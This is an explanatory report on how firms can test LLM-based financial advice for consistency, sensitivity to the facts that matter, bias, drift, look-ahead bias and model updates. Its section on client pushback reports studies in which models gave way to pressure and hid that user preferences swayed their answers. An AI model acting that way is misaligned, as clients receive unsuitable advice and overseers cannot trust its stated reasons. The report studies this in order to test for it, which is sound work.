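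Human experts are not perfectly consistent either. Wang and Wang compared older OpenAI models with experts who had labelled the tone of sentences from financial news. The models were more consistent than the experts on over half of the sentences and less consistent on fewer than 9%. Even on sentences where the experts disagreed considerably, 97% to 98% of the models' runs agreed. This helps researchers who label text, but in advice it can hide real doubt about what a client meant, because a model may give the same answer 50 times when experienced advisers would disagree.

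### Rewording the question

Clients rarely send identical messages, so a firm also needs to know whether rewording a message changes the advice. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, treats repeated runs and paraphrases as separate tests. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester misspells several words in the example client's message, runs each version once, and gets different advice. This is weak evidence that the spelling matters, because two runs of the original message disagree 27% of the time. The tester has to run each version many times. If 17 of 20 runs recommend repaying the card for the original and 9 of 20 do for the misspelt version, the spelling has probably made a difference. If 15 of 20 do for the misspelt version, the difference could easily be chance.

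*Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) had three models label the same financial text with different prompts. Changing the prompt lowered agreement more than rerunning the same prompt did. The models it tested are now old.

Bakshi and colleagues tried three new versions of their prompt on current models. One told the model it had to act in the client's best interest, another put the client's details in the first person, and the last asked for a split between shares, bonds and cash. They measured how strongly the advice responded when a client's answer about risk changed. That response was between 12 and 18 points with the original prompt, and none of the new versions moved it by more than 2.5 points. This is encouraging, but the measure would stay the same even if a prompt raised the recommended proportion of shares by 10 points for every client.

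Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that real people had written and replaced the figures with those of a simulated client, which kept each writer's style. Testers could also use this technique to get realistic wordings. However, people differ in what they choose to mention as well as in style. Messages that raised worries about inflation or recession led GPT-5.2 to recommend saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding 2 points less in shares, which may be a sensible response. A tester who uses real messages therefore has to separate the effect of how people write from the effect of what they say.

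| Change | Version that keeps the client's case the same | Version that may alter it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I owe £6,000 on a credit card" | "I have a £6,000 credit card", which may be the limit |
| Spelling | "credit crad" | "£4,000" instead of "£40,000" |
| Order of facts | The house comes before the debt | "I need the money after I clear the card" |
| Length | Two added paragraphs about her garden | Two added paragraphs about leaving her job |
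| Language | A full translation into Polish | A translation that turns "three years" into "a few years" |

To check that two versions mean the same thing, the firm can ask two advisers to list the client's facts from each version without seeing the original. If the lists differ, the tester drops or corrects that version. If a version is in another language, a second translator can turn it back into English before the advisers read it. For large numbers of versions, software can help by testing whether each message implies the other. A general score for similar wording is not enough, because "I need the money in three years" and "I won't need the money for three years" are worded almost identically, but only the first sets a date.

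The check should keep differences that the system ought to handle. For example, a Spanish speaker may write forty thousand as "40.000", and the check should count it as an error if a system reads this as forty.

An average can also hide a wording that often fails. If nine wordings produce suitable advice 99% of the time and a tenth does so 59% of the time, the average is 95%. The tenth wording might come mostly from clients with dyslexia or limited English, so a firm should also report the result for the worst wording. These are all honest messages, and wording meant to mislead the system needs different tests.

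### Whether varied wording matters

Much of the variation between replies is harmless, and human advisers also vary their wording. One biography of Feynman may give his birthplace as Queens and another as New York City, and both are correct. Wang and Wang found that summaries and other written answers kept almost the same meaning over 50 runs, with an average similarity above 0.94 on a scale where 1 is identical, although their length typically varied by 8% to 15%.

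Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, summarising client information and writing database queries. They ran each task 16 times under each condition and counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched. At temperature 0, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time. A model with 120 billion parameters gave identical outputs in 12.5% of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that firms should prefer small models for regulated work because auditors need to reproduce an output months later.

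The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The 12.5% measures matching text, not how often the differing outputs would have led to different decisions. Khatchadourian and Franco also acknowledge that their test measures repeatability rather than correctness. They attribute the large model's inconsistency to its architecture, but Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice the size by changing the server software. For an audit, a firm can also keep a copy of what it sent, which is better evidence of what the client received than rerunning the model.

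Differences in wording can change the substance of advice even when the recommended portfolio is the same. A client who reads that shares "can fall in the short term" may invest money that she would have kept back if the letter had said she could lose £12,000 before she buys her house.

It therefore makes sense to divide each reply into parts and set a separate standard for each. The recommendation and the amounts should match within the firm's tolerance, the warnings should all be present and equally clear, and the reasons should rest on the same facts. The greeting and sentence order can vary freely. Khatchadourian and Franco did part of this with a separate check on figures and cited documents, which allowed numbers to differ by 5%, a tolerance they took from accounting practice. On £40,000, that would allow a difference of £2,000, which may be too much for a client who needs the full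 amount for a deposit.

### Making answers more consistent

The easiest remedy is for the firm to set the temperature to 0 where it can, stay on one version of the model and fix the order of search results. This mainly helps with audits and with finding faults. It does little for clients who word the same question differently, since even an added comma changes the input. It can also make the system repeat a mistake. If the most probable answer to a message is a mistaken recommendation to buy shares, the system will give that answer every time it receives the message.

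Majority voting runs the case several times and uses the most common answer. If each run in the example has an independent 15% chance of recommending shares, a majority of three runs will do so about 6% of the time and a majority of five about 3%. Wang and Wang found that most of the gain in consistency came within the first three to five runs. However, voting makes the more common answer even more common. If 60% of runs recommend shares, a majority of five will do so about 68% of the time.

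The firm can also send the case to an adviser unless all five runs give the same answer. In the example, all five would wrongly recommend shares in about one in 13,000 cases. But they would all recommend repaying the debt only 44% of the time, so more than half of these clients would need an adviser.

In rule-based calculation, ordinary software makes the decision instead of the language model. The model reads the client's message and fills in her savings, her debt, the interest rates and the date she needs the money. The software then compares the rates, recommends repaying the card, and applies the firm's five-year limit on shares to the other £34,000. The same facts always produce the same advice, and she can correct the figures on a screen before the software uses them.

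The model may still read a message differently between runs, but narrow tasks of this kind seem to vary less. In the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, converting advice into numbers produced about a quarter as much variation in the equity share as the whole process did. Four of the five models that Khatchadourian and Franco tested wrote identical database queries in all 16 runs, even with a little randomness switched on. However, rules cover only the situations that someone foresaw, so a client who wants to lend the money to her brother may not fit any of them.

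With templates, advisers approve a letter for each recommendation and the software fills in the names and amounts, so every client who gets the same recommendation gets the same warning about losses. Targeted support already works in a similar way, because the firm prepares each suggestion in advance. The system can still pick the wrong template, and a well-written letter may make that mistake harder for the client to spot.

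## Whether advice follows the facts that matter

A system that gives every client the same advice would pass repeat and rewording tests. To detect this problem, a tester has to change a fact that matters and check that the advice changes too.

### Testing without a right answer

Ordinary software tests compare an output with the correct answer, but advice often has more than one. If the 52-year-old client with £40,000 did not need the money for 15 years, one good adviser might put half of it in shares and another 70%. Both would probably agree, though, that she should not hold more in shares if she needed the money sooner. A metamorphic test checks such a rule. The tester runs a case, changes one thing, runs it again and compares the two outputs.

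Software engineers used metamorphic tests long before large language models existed. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool for running these tests on language models, an approach it describes as "unexpectedly underexplored". The tool covers 36 of the 191 rules its developers had collected. Those rules are for general language tasks, so a firm has to write its own for advice.

### Six rules for one client

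The suitable plan for the example client, who has card debt and wants to buy a house in three years, contains no shares, so shortening that period could not reduce her share holding. To test the effect of a shorter period, the tester therefore starts from a version in which she buys the house in 15 years.

Suppose the tester runs both versions of each test 20 times on an invented system, pairs the runs, and counts the pairs that break the rule.

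| Change | What the advice should do | Pairs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The house purchase moves from 15 years away to 3 | The amount in shares does not rise | 0 of 20 |
| She has already cleared the card | The advice to repay it disappears | 1 of 20 |
| The card's interest rate rises from 24% to 30% | The amount she repays does not fall | 0 of 20 |
| She signs as Stephen instead of Susan | No amount moves by more than £1,500 | 2 of 20 |
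| She phones, and speaks the same words in a different accent | No amount moves by more than £1,500 | 6 of 20 |
| She says she enjoys taking risks, but the house is still 3 years away | The advice still contains no shares | 9 of 20 |

The system breaks the rules in 18 of 120 pairs, which gives it an overall score of 85%. That score is of little use because half of the failures come from one rule. A client who says she enjoys risk gets unsuitable advice 45% of the time. If the system puts her £34,000 in shares, a 30% fall would cost her £10,200. Telling a client to repay a card she has already cleared is also a mistake, but it costs her little. The firm should therefore report each rule separately and allow fewer failures on the rules where a failure does more harm.

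As with rewording, the tester has to compare the results for the name and the accent with those for pairs of identical messages. If 2 of 20 identical pairs differ by more than £1,500, the name has no visible effect, and the six failures for the accent could still be chance. With 200 pairs of each kind, 60 failures for the accent against 20 for identical messages would almost certainly not be chance.

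A system that recommends savings accounts to everyone would pass five of these rules. It would also pass the rule about the cleared card unless the tester checks that the original advice told her to repay the card. A good set of rules therefore has to include some cases where a change in the facts must change the advice.

Advice can pass a rule about direction and still be unsuitable. A system that recommends 90% in shares for 15 years and 60% for 3 years is right to recommend less for the shorter period, but 60% is still wrong for the client.

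### What models do with a client's facts

*Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023), an early experiment, compared GPT-4 with a professional automated adviser by giving both the same details about four American investors. The investors were either 30 years old with 40 years to invest or 60 with 5 years, and had either a high or a low tolerance for risk. For those with a high tolerance, both advisers recommended putting 90% in shares when the period was long. When it was short, the automated adviser cut this to 39%, but GPT-4 cut it only to 63%.

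GPT-4 reacted more strongly to risk tolerance. For the 30-year-old, a low tolerance reduced the proportion it put in shares from 90% to 40%, compared with 55% at the automated adviser. Fieberg and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could give suitable advice, partly because its portfolios would have performed at least as well between December 2016 and May 2023. Past returns are weak evidence of suitability, since a 60-year-old with five years to invest could have lost heavily in a different period.

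Larger experiments have since measured how much each fact affects the advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients, varied ten characteristics almost independently, and asked GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models to build a portfolio for each client from 20 products. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the portfolios from the clients' characteristics, and calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the weight in predicting GPT-4o's allocation to shares, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4.

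To summarise this, they squared the weights and added them up. The total would be 0.1 if ten characteristics each had 10% of the weight (10 × 0.1²), and 1 if one characteristic had all of it. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, almost all of it from risk tolerance, which had 88% of the weight (0.88² ≈ 0.77).

About one in four of the invented clients had an investment period of one to five years. The example firm's policy requires keeping such clients out of shares. If GPT-4o had done so, the period alone would have carried much more than the 12% of the weight that was left for all the other facts. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly across the facts. When Ross and Lo made the models search the web first, the portfolios became more diversified, but the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios also became more alike across clients.

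GPT-5.2 also responded to another important fact, the loss of a job, but it overreacted. Choukhmane and colleagues found that, in simulated lives, it advised sharp cuts in spending after a job loss even when the person had enough savings to cut less. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra did much the same. A more detailed prompt, which set out the person's finances and asked for advice over a lifetime, made the cuts smaller.

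### How far advice should move

A rule about the direction of a change doesn't specify its size, which matters a great deal for risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues used a survey in which American households answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. Of the households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven current models the details of 800 of these households, changing only the answer and keeping all other facts at their 2007 values. Where the answer had changed, the recommended proportion in shares moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, which is £9,600 to £14,000 on £40,000.

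Some of the 41% had really changed their minds, but others probably gave a careless answer once. If an answer is partly noise, an adviser should discount it. Bakshi and colleagues calculate the discount as

*λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)*

where *ρ* is the correlation between people's two answers (0.47), and *R²* is the share of the variation in answers that other facts, such as age and income, can predict (0.21). This makes *λ* about 0.33. If a client's answer is one level bolder than her other facts suggest, the best estimate is that she is really about a third of a level bolder. The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this discount would allow.

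That multiple depends on the assumptions. The financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so more of the changes may have been real than the formula allows. Even with a correlation of 0.8, which is higher than repeat surveys usually find, six of the models moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should have, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved about the right amount. The calculation also takes as given the weight each model puts on attitude, so it doesn't test whether that weight is sensible.

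The finding is a problem for metamorphic tests that expect bolder clients to get more shares, because they reward a system for responding strongly even to an answer the client would not repeat next month. A firm with returning clients could run their old and new answers through the system and measure how much the advice changes.

### Names, sex and accent

Changing a client's name or sex should usually not change the advice. Sex may be relevant to how long a pension has to last, because women live longer on average, but it doesn't matter for money the client is saving to buy a house in three years.

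Choukhmane and colleagues took real people's messages that did not reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The share GPT-5.2 recommended putting in diversified stock funds was 0.54 percentage points lower with the female label. It was a further 0.96 points lower when a woman had written the message, whichever label was added. Men mentioned stocks more often and women mentioned debt more often, and good advice should respond to what people say, so this second gap is not necessarily bias. Labels for race had no clear effect.

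On £40,000, a bias of 0.54 percentage points is £216, so the rule that allows £1,500 would not flag it for any client. Only an average over many clients can show a bias this small, but it still matters if it affects every woman the firm advises.

The gaps are much larger when the model has to guess facts. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 replies from GPT-4o to invented Indian clients whose profiles gave details such as sex, age and education but not wealth. The model had to estimate how much money each client had before and after its advice. It assumed that men started with 60% more than otherwise identical women. The gap after advice was 47%, and it fell to 8% when the profile also named the client's district. GPT-4o is an old model, but GPT-5.2's smaller gap came from a different test, so the two results don't show how much newer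 models have improved. The practical lesson is to give the system the client's actual finances, so that it doesn't have to guess them from the client's sex.

Testers can also find bias that isn't there. If a firm compares 36 pairs of names at the usual 5% level of significance, it should expect about two false alarms. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study, cites a test of models on hiring, lending and medical cases in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after correcting for false alarms. In that test, asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did. The pain study also cites evidence that dialect alone can lead models to make racist decisions.

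Accents can cause a simpler problem in a telephone service, where software turns speech into text before the model sees it. If the software transcribes "three years" as "thirty years", the model may give advice that fits the transcript but not the client. Testers should keep the transcripts so they can distinguish transcription errors from bias in the model, because the two need different remedies.

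### Leanings towards products and companies

Advice can also depend on irrelevant facts about the products. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 put 80% of the young, risk-tolerant investor's money into American assets, while the automated adviser put in 47%. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) warned that systematic preferences for particular products could push many customers' money into the same few investments. A PLOS ONE study, summarised in the University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025), concluded that language models "reinforce investment biases and increase portfolio risks of private investors".

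A firm can test whether a system's advice depends on the relevant facts by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a company's name. It asks the system to choose between two funds that track the same index, one charging 0.1% a year and the other 0.5%, then swaps the companies' names and asks again. The system should recommend the cheaper fund both times. If it recommends the same company both times, it is biased toward that company, which is particularly serious when the company is the firm itself. The test works only if the names carry no relevant information, so the tester should not use a company with a record of failing its customers.

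Irrelevant material can also change a model's choices without changing its stated view of the risks. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), models received images unrelated to the investment and then chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Cheerful images made the risky choice 16.8 percentage points more common, but the models' estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good barely changed. Testers would miss this if they only asked the system about the risks, so they have to check the recommendation itself.

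### Facts that are missing or wrong

The rules so far assume that the client has supplied the facts. To test what happens when she hasn't, the tester deletes one fact at a time. If the message doesn't say when the client needs the money, the system should ask. Suppose in 20 runs it asks 8 times, recommends shares 9 times on the assumption that the money is for retirement, and recommends savings 3 times. It scores 8 out of 20, because the three savings recommendations were lucky guesses and earn no credit. The tester should also delete facts that don't matter, such as the name of her bank, and count unnecessary questions, since a client who has to answer 40 of them may give up.

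Models also differ in what they assume. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that each one had a default attitude to risk. Llama leaned cautious, Gemini was moderately bold and very consistent, and GPT was moderately aggressive and varied most.

Clients who leave facts out may be the ones who most need help. People who knew less about finance gave less information in their messages, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the study by Choukhmane and colleagues. In the simulations, people who followed the advice from those messages had $46,000 less at age 60, or about 4%. Test messages that the firm's staff write will tend to be too complete.

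Clients sometimes get a fact wrong. In September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, although savers can pay only £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot did not notice the mistake. The question was one of 40 that Which? put to six tools, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* TechRound reports scores of 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI, but these also cover travel, law and other subjects. The companies have since released newer models, but Which? still warned in 2026 that people who use chatbots could get misleading or incorrect advice.

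A single trap question shows only that the tool missed one mistake. A better test asks the question twice, once with £20,000 and once with £25,000, and requires a correction only for £25,000. This also catches a system that questions every figure.

### Contradictory answers

Clients also contradict themselves, and one experiment found that this can reverse the advice they get. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 volunteers each played an investor whose preferences were described in a short story. An adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, had to identify three of the investor's preferences by asking questions. It got 70% of them right on average, against 85% for a human expert. For the investor who liked risk, it got 53%, about the same as guessing, while the expert got 89%.

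Some of these volunteers confused growth shares with value shares, or said they liked an industry that rises and falls with the economy and then asked for shares that don't. In such cases, the model sometimes recorded a preference the volunteer had not expressed.

The volunteers then discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse. Volunteers whose adviser knew nothing about their preferences scored 0.11. Those whose adviser had got most of their preferences right scored 0.48. Volunteers whose adviser had not got most of them right scored −0.23, which was worse than when the adviser knew nothing about their preferences.

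The volunteers rated the advisers with and without a profile almost equally. They also said they would rather use an outgoing adviser than a more conscientious one, although the outgoing one left them with worse rankings (0.12 against 0.26). A firm therefore can't use customer satisfaction to measure whether its advice follows the facts.

Current models do well if someone tells them what to ask. Bakshi and colleagues showed seven models a client's earlier answer about risk and a new answer that differed by one level. When the models advised immediately, the proportion in shares moved by 33.5 points. When the adviser first asked a fixed question and the client replied that she had picked the wrong statement, the proportion moved by 1.9 points. When she replied that she had really changed her mind, it moved slightly further than when the models advised immediately.

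This was close to a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and wrote clear replies. A simpler remedy, telling the model that such answers are unreliable, raised the recommended allocation to shares from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any risk. The increase may correct for careless answers, but it also overrides the wishes of clients who meant what they said.

### When the client pushes back

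Suppose the example client doesn't like being told to use savings accounts. She writes that her colleague doubled his money, then that she doesn't care about risk, then that she just wants the name of a good fund. None of this changes her finances or when she plans to buy the house. If the system eventually recommends shares, it has given way to pressure, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions with known answers about company accounts. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2 got 87% right both before and after a user rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 89% to 69%. Accuracy fell further when the prompt instead included invented user preferences and beliefs that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 fell to 49%, Opus 4.5 to 55% and Gemini 3 Pro from 83% to 24%.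 In most of their wrong answers, the models did not mention that the user's preferences had influenced them.

Adding a model to remove such material from the input raised GPT-5.2's score from 49% to 67%. This is harder to do in financial advice, where the system has to consider the client's preferences. The tested models are also several versions old, and reading accounts is a different task from judging suitability, so the results only suggest a risk that firms could test for.

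A good test applies pressure without adding facts. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of models that make auditing judgements, kept the evidence fixed while a partner, a colleague, an outside reviewer or the client's finance chief pushed for one conclusion or its opposite. Pushing both ways matters because a system that always drifts towards caution would seem to resist pressure if testers only pushed it towards shares.

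Small weaknesses become serious in long conversations. If a system has a 95% chance of keeping to suitable advice each time the client pushes, it has about a 60% chance of doing so through ten pushes (0.95¹⁰). At 99%, the chance is about 90%. The tester should therefore record when the advice first becomes unsuitable, as well as whether the last message is acceptable.

The system must still take objections into account, because some contain a new fact. If the client writes that her parents will pay for the house, shares may become reasonable for part of the money. A test should pair that message with an equally forceful one that contains no new information, and require the advice to change only in response to the first.

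A harder case is a client who learns which fact is blocking the advice she wants and changes her answer. She may write, "Fine, say I need it in fifteen years." The system should ask whether the house plan has really changed, because otherwise its advice may not suit her actual circumstances. Lawyers face a similar problem with clients who tell one side of a story. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests AI models in legal consultations, checks separately whether the model picked up the client's account and whether it corrected disputed parts against the court record. Models sometimes built a legal argument on the client's unchecked account. An advice firm could run a similar test by including a claim that its own records contradict, such as a client's statement that she can withdraw her pension at once.

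### Whether the rules favour one school of advice

Experts disagree about what good advice is, so a rule for how advice should change with a client's circumstances may only measure whether a system agrees with whoever wrote the rule. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which robo-advisers turned similar questionnaires into very different portfolios, and human advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. Many competent advisers would fail a test that required them to cut a client's shares by 20 percentage points when the client has ten fewer years to invest.

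The disagreement extends to which facts should count. In textbook portfolio theory, as Fieberg and colleagues summarise it, an investor's attitude to risk alone determines the right mix of safe and risky assets. On that view, there is nothing obviously wrong with GPT-4o giving risk tolerance 88% of the weight. Ross and Lo reply that they can judge the advice without knowing the right portfolio, because suitability requires an adviser to consider a client's capacity for risk as well as her willingness to take it. A system that responds almost entirely to willingness does not meet that requirement.

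This reply seems right for regulated advice. A firm responsible for giving suitable advice can't choose a theory in which capacity for loss doesn't matter. The same reasoning supports most of the rules for the example client. If she has no card debt, there is none to repay. The firm can't learn anything about her aims, finances, knowledge or capacity for loss from her name. If she needs all her money for a house in three years, she can't afford a large loss, however much she enjoys risk. The rule about the card's interest rate is arithmetic, since repaying a debt at 30% saves her more than repaying one at 24%.

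The rule about the investment period is more open to dispute. Some advisers would cut the amount in shares as the date approaches, while some textbook theorists would leave it alone. Requiring only that the amount does not rise allows both approaches, whereas requiring it to fall would mark the theorists wrong. The looser rule is fairer, but a system that ignores the period completely would also pass.

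A firm can close that gap with its own policy, such as the example firm's five-year limit on shares. The test then measures whether the system follows the policy, which is fair if the firm has put the policy in writing, but it can't show that five years is the right limit. Another firm with a three-year limit could also get a perfect score from a system that gives different advice to a client who needs her money in four years. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from scores against firms' own policies which system serves her better.

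## Changes in markets, rules and the model itself

The pension provider's system could pass every test in January and give worse advice by December, even if nobody at the firm has changed it. Its clients may no longer resemble the people in the test cases, markets may have moved, a tax or product rule may have changed, or the supplier may have updated the model. The firm has to check for each of these changes separately, because a check for one can miss the others.

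### A different mix of clients

Suppose half of the provider's test cases were clients who needed their money within five years. After launch, an advertisement for first-time buyers brings in new customers, and 70% of clients now need their money within five years. Respondents to the FCA called this kind of change data drift, and said a model can become increasingly erratic as firms use it in conditions further from those its developers prepared it for.

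The population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores, measures how far the mix has moved. For each group of clients, the firm takes the share it expected, *e*, and the actual share now, *a*, and adds up over the groups:

*PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Clients who need their money within five years contribute (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5), or 0.067. The others contribute (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5), or 0.102. The total is about 0.17. An unchanged mix gives 0. A rise or a fall in any group's share adds to the total, so changes in different groups can't cancel out.

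Under a common rule of thumb, an index value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 needs a closer look, and a higher value means the mix has changed a lot. These cut-offs are conventions and have no particular connection to the quality of advice. If the system gives suitable advice to 88% of clients who need their money soon and 98% of the rest, the new mix lowers its overall rate from 93% to 91%. If the two rates are swapped, the overall rate rises from 93% to 95%, but the index is 0.17 in both cases.

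The index also depends on how the firm groups its clients. Grouping them by investment period would miss a rise in the number who have card debts or write in Polish. Finer groups catch more changes but cause more false alarms. With ten groups of equal size and only 100 clients in each of the two samples, the index averages nearly 0.2 by chance alone. The index stays at 0 if a tax rule changes but the clients stay the same, even though the advice is now wrong.

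Some respondents told the FCA that firms should look less at the model and more at who gets accepted, denied, flagged or scored, and why. They called changes in these results outcome drift. An advice firm could track how often the system recommends shares to each group of clients, how often it refers them to an adviser, and how many recommendations advisers judge unsuitable in a monthly sample. These measures can reveal problems even when the cause is outside the model, such as reviewers who have stopped reading the drafts.

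Outcomes can take years to appear and can be ambiguous, though. A client who wrongly put her house deposit into shares may not lose money for two years, and may never lose any. Some changes in the system's recommendations are also correct. If more clients need their money soon, the system should recommend shares less often overall, so the firm has to compare similar clients over time, such as those with 15 years to invest. The firm also has to update its monitoring as the system changes, and The Paypers reports that the FCA found firms that had not done this.

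### Back-tests and what the model remembers

The traditional way to check a financial model against changing markets is a back-test. The tester gives the model data from, say, 2018, has it choose investments, and calculates what they would have earned since. This is a fair test of a formula that uses only data available at the time, but the training data of a language model trained in 2024 probably includes what happened next. The model's choices may therefore reflect recall of which investments did well rather than prediction, a problem called look-ahead bias.

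Returns that depend on memory disappear once the model has to trade in a period it has not read about. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, found that back-tested returns often collapse in such periods. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models whose training text stopped before the trading period with counterparts whose text ran past it. The later text raised the average return of DatedGPT itself by about a sixth, from 28.3 to 33.0 hundredths of a percentage point, and that of another model by nearly two-thirds, from 5.9 to 9.7. A third model gained nothing, but it also predicted poorly without the later text.

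Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed a method that weakens the influence of remembered outcomes while a model writes its answer, without retraining the model. They tested it on five small models and the shares of five very large companies. The largest average correction to a model's returns within its training period was −67.1%. Back-tests may still be useful for ranking models, though they seem less reliable for predicting what a model will earn. Across eleven models, rankings inside the training period already matched those outside it fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78, and the correction raised this to 0.85.

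The same problem affects the 2023 experiment in which GPT-4's portfolios did at least as well as an automated adviser's between December 2016 and May 2023. GPT-4's training text ran mostly to September 2021, so it may have covered roughly the first three-quarters of that period.

Memorised market history can also distort a test of suitability. Suppose a tester sets a case in February 2020, and the client needs her money in three years. A model may recommend savings accounts because its training data covers the crash of the following month. It passes the test, but it may recommend shares to a client in the same position today, because its training data doesn't cover what markets do next.

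Testers can avoid this by using only data from after the model's training period. The end of that period is not always clear, so *FinCutBench* (2026) scores models on dated financial questions month by month, and estimates both when accuracy starts to fall and where the model's knowledge ends. But collecting enough new data to judge returns takes a long time. If a portfolio beats its benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and that lead typically varies by 5 points from year to year, it takes about 25 years for the average lead to reach twice its standard error (5 / √25 = 1 point). The supplier will have replaced the model many times by then. Testers of financial advice can make better use of new data by checking whether recommendations stay suitable as prices and interest rates change, which doesn't require waiting for returns.

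### Invented crises

A model may have memorised every famous crash, so a firm can test it on an invented one. A few respondents asked the FCA to simulate how a model performs in a crisis, including sudden changes in markets, regulation or data.

For the pension provider, the test might simulate a month in which shares fall 30%, savings rates change every week, and a property fund stops letting investors withdraw. The tester feeds matching prices and news reports into the system and reruns the usual cases. The system should still recommend savings accounts to the client who needs her £34,000 in three years. It should not tell a client with 15 years to invest to sell everything merely because she writes that she is frightened, although it should take it seriously if she has lost her job. It should not advise either client to put money into the closed fund as if she could take it out at any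 time.

The test should also cover the people and software around the model. Suppose the system handles 10,000 conversations a day and refers 5% of them to advisers, so advisers see 500 cases. If a crash triples the number of conversations and doubles the referral rate, advisers face 3,000 cases a day. Their checks will probably be slower or less careful than in the firm's tests.

Invented crises are limited to what the tester can imagine. The next real crisis may involve something else, so passing the test shows only that the system copes with the kinds of trouble the firm thought of.

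### New tax and product rules

Rule changes are easier to test than market changes because they take effect on a known date. In November 2025, the UK government announced that from 6 April 2027 savers under 65 would be able to put only £12,000 a year into cash ISAs, although the total ISA allowance would stay at £20,000. Suppose the 52-year-old client asks in March 2027 where to keep her £34,000. Under the old limit, she could put £20,000 into a cash ISA before the tax year ends and the other £14,000 a few weeks later. The second payment would exceed the new limit by £2,000.

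To catch this mistake, the firm can write questions whose right answers depend on the date and put them to the model before and after each change. Some could cover the rise in the normal minimum pension age from 55 to 57 on 6 April 2028.

| Date of the question | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2027 | I'm 52. How much can I pay into a cash ISA this tax year? | Up to £20,000 |
| 6 April 2027 | The same question | Up to £12,000 |
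| May 2027 | I paid £15,000 into a cash ISA in February. Was that too much? | No |
| July 2027 | I turned 55 in June. Can I start taking my pension now? | Normally yes |
| July 2027 | I turned 55 in June. Can I wait and start in May 2028? | Normally no, not before June 2029 |

A system that applies the newest rule to every payment fails the third question, and one that looks only at the rule in force when the client writes fails the last. The correct answers depend on the government's plans staying as announced, so someone has to update them after every Budget.

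Running the test set with and without the firm's document library helps show why a system fails. If it fails only without the library, the model's memory is out of date but the documents make up for it, which is acceptable as long as the search always finds the right document. If it also fails with the library, either the search returned an old page or the model didn't use the new one, and the firm can check the retrieved passages to see which. The set needs similar questions about products, because a fund can close or raise its charges at any time.

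### A new version of the model

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the Bank of England's 2026 survey and 53% of those that mattered most to firms, according to Lewis Silkin. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers continuously update large models without users being able to see the changes, and that they may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error. A firm therefore can't tell from the documentation how an update will affect its advice.

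An update can change a model's behaviour considerably. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days because it had made the model more sycophantic. After a similar update, an advice system that had done well on the firm's tests of client pressure could do badly on them.

Changing the model can also change how the rest of the system works. Ross and Lo had models from two other companies compare the reasons GPT-4o gave for its recommendations with and without web search, and did the same for GPT-5.4. The judges rated the reasons given with search as more thorough in 83% of comparisons for GPT-5.4 but only 23% for GPT-4o. A firm that had turned search off because it made GPT-4o's explanations less thorough would need to test search again after upgrading to GPT-5.4.

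The main safeguard is a regression test, which means rerunning a fixed set of cases on every new version before clients use it. Two versions can get the same total score but fail on different clients, so the firm should count the cases where the advice changes from suitable to unsuitable, and compare that number with the changes between two runs of the old version.

Many suppliers let business customers stay on a dated version for a while, so they can run the old and new versions side by side. Customers still have to move eventually, and Mills counted more than 20 releases of leading models between late 2025 and July 2026. Where a supplier can change the model without notice, the firm can run a few dozen test cases every day and investigate any sudden shift in the answers. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) recommends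 live monitoring for any model that affects consumer outcomes, with controls that trigger when the model moves outside expected limits, because checking a model at launch does not detect drift.

The fixed test cases also go out of date. A recommendation that advisers approved in 2026 may be wrong under the 2027 tax rules, so a new model could fail the test by giving the correct answer. The firm therefore has to review the approved answers as well as the system's. It also needs a fallback in case a new version fails after the supplier has retired the old one. Lewis Silkin notes that many firms called their cloud suppliers both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

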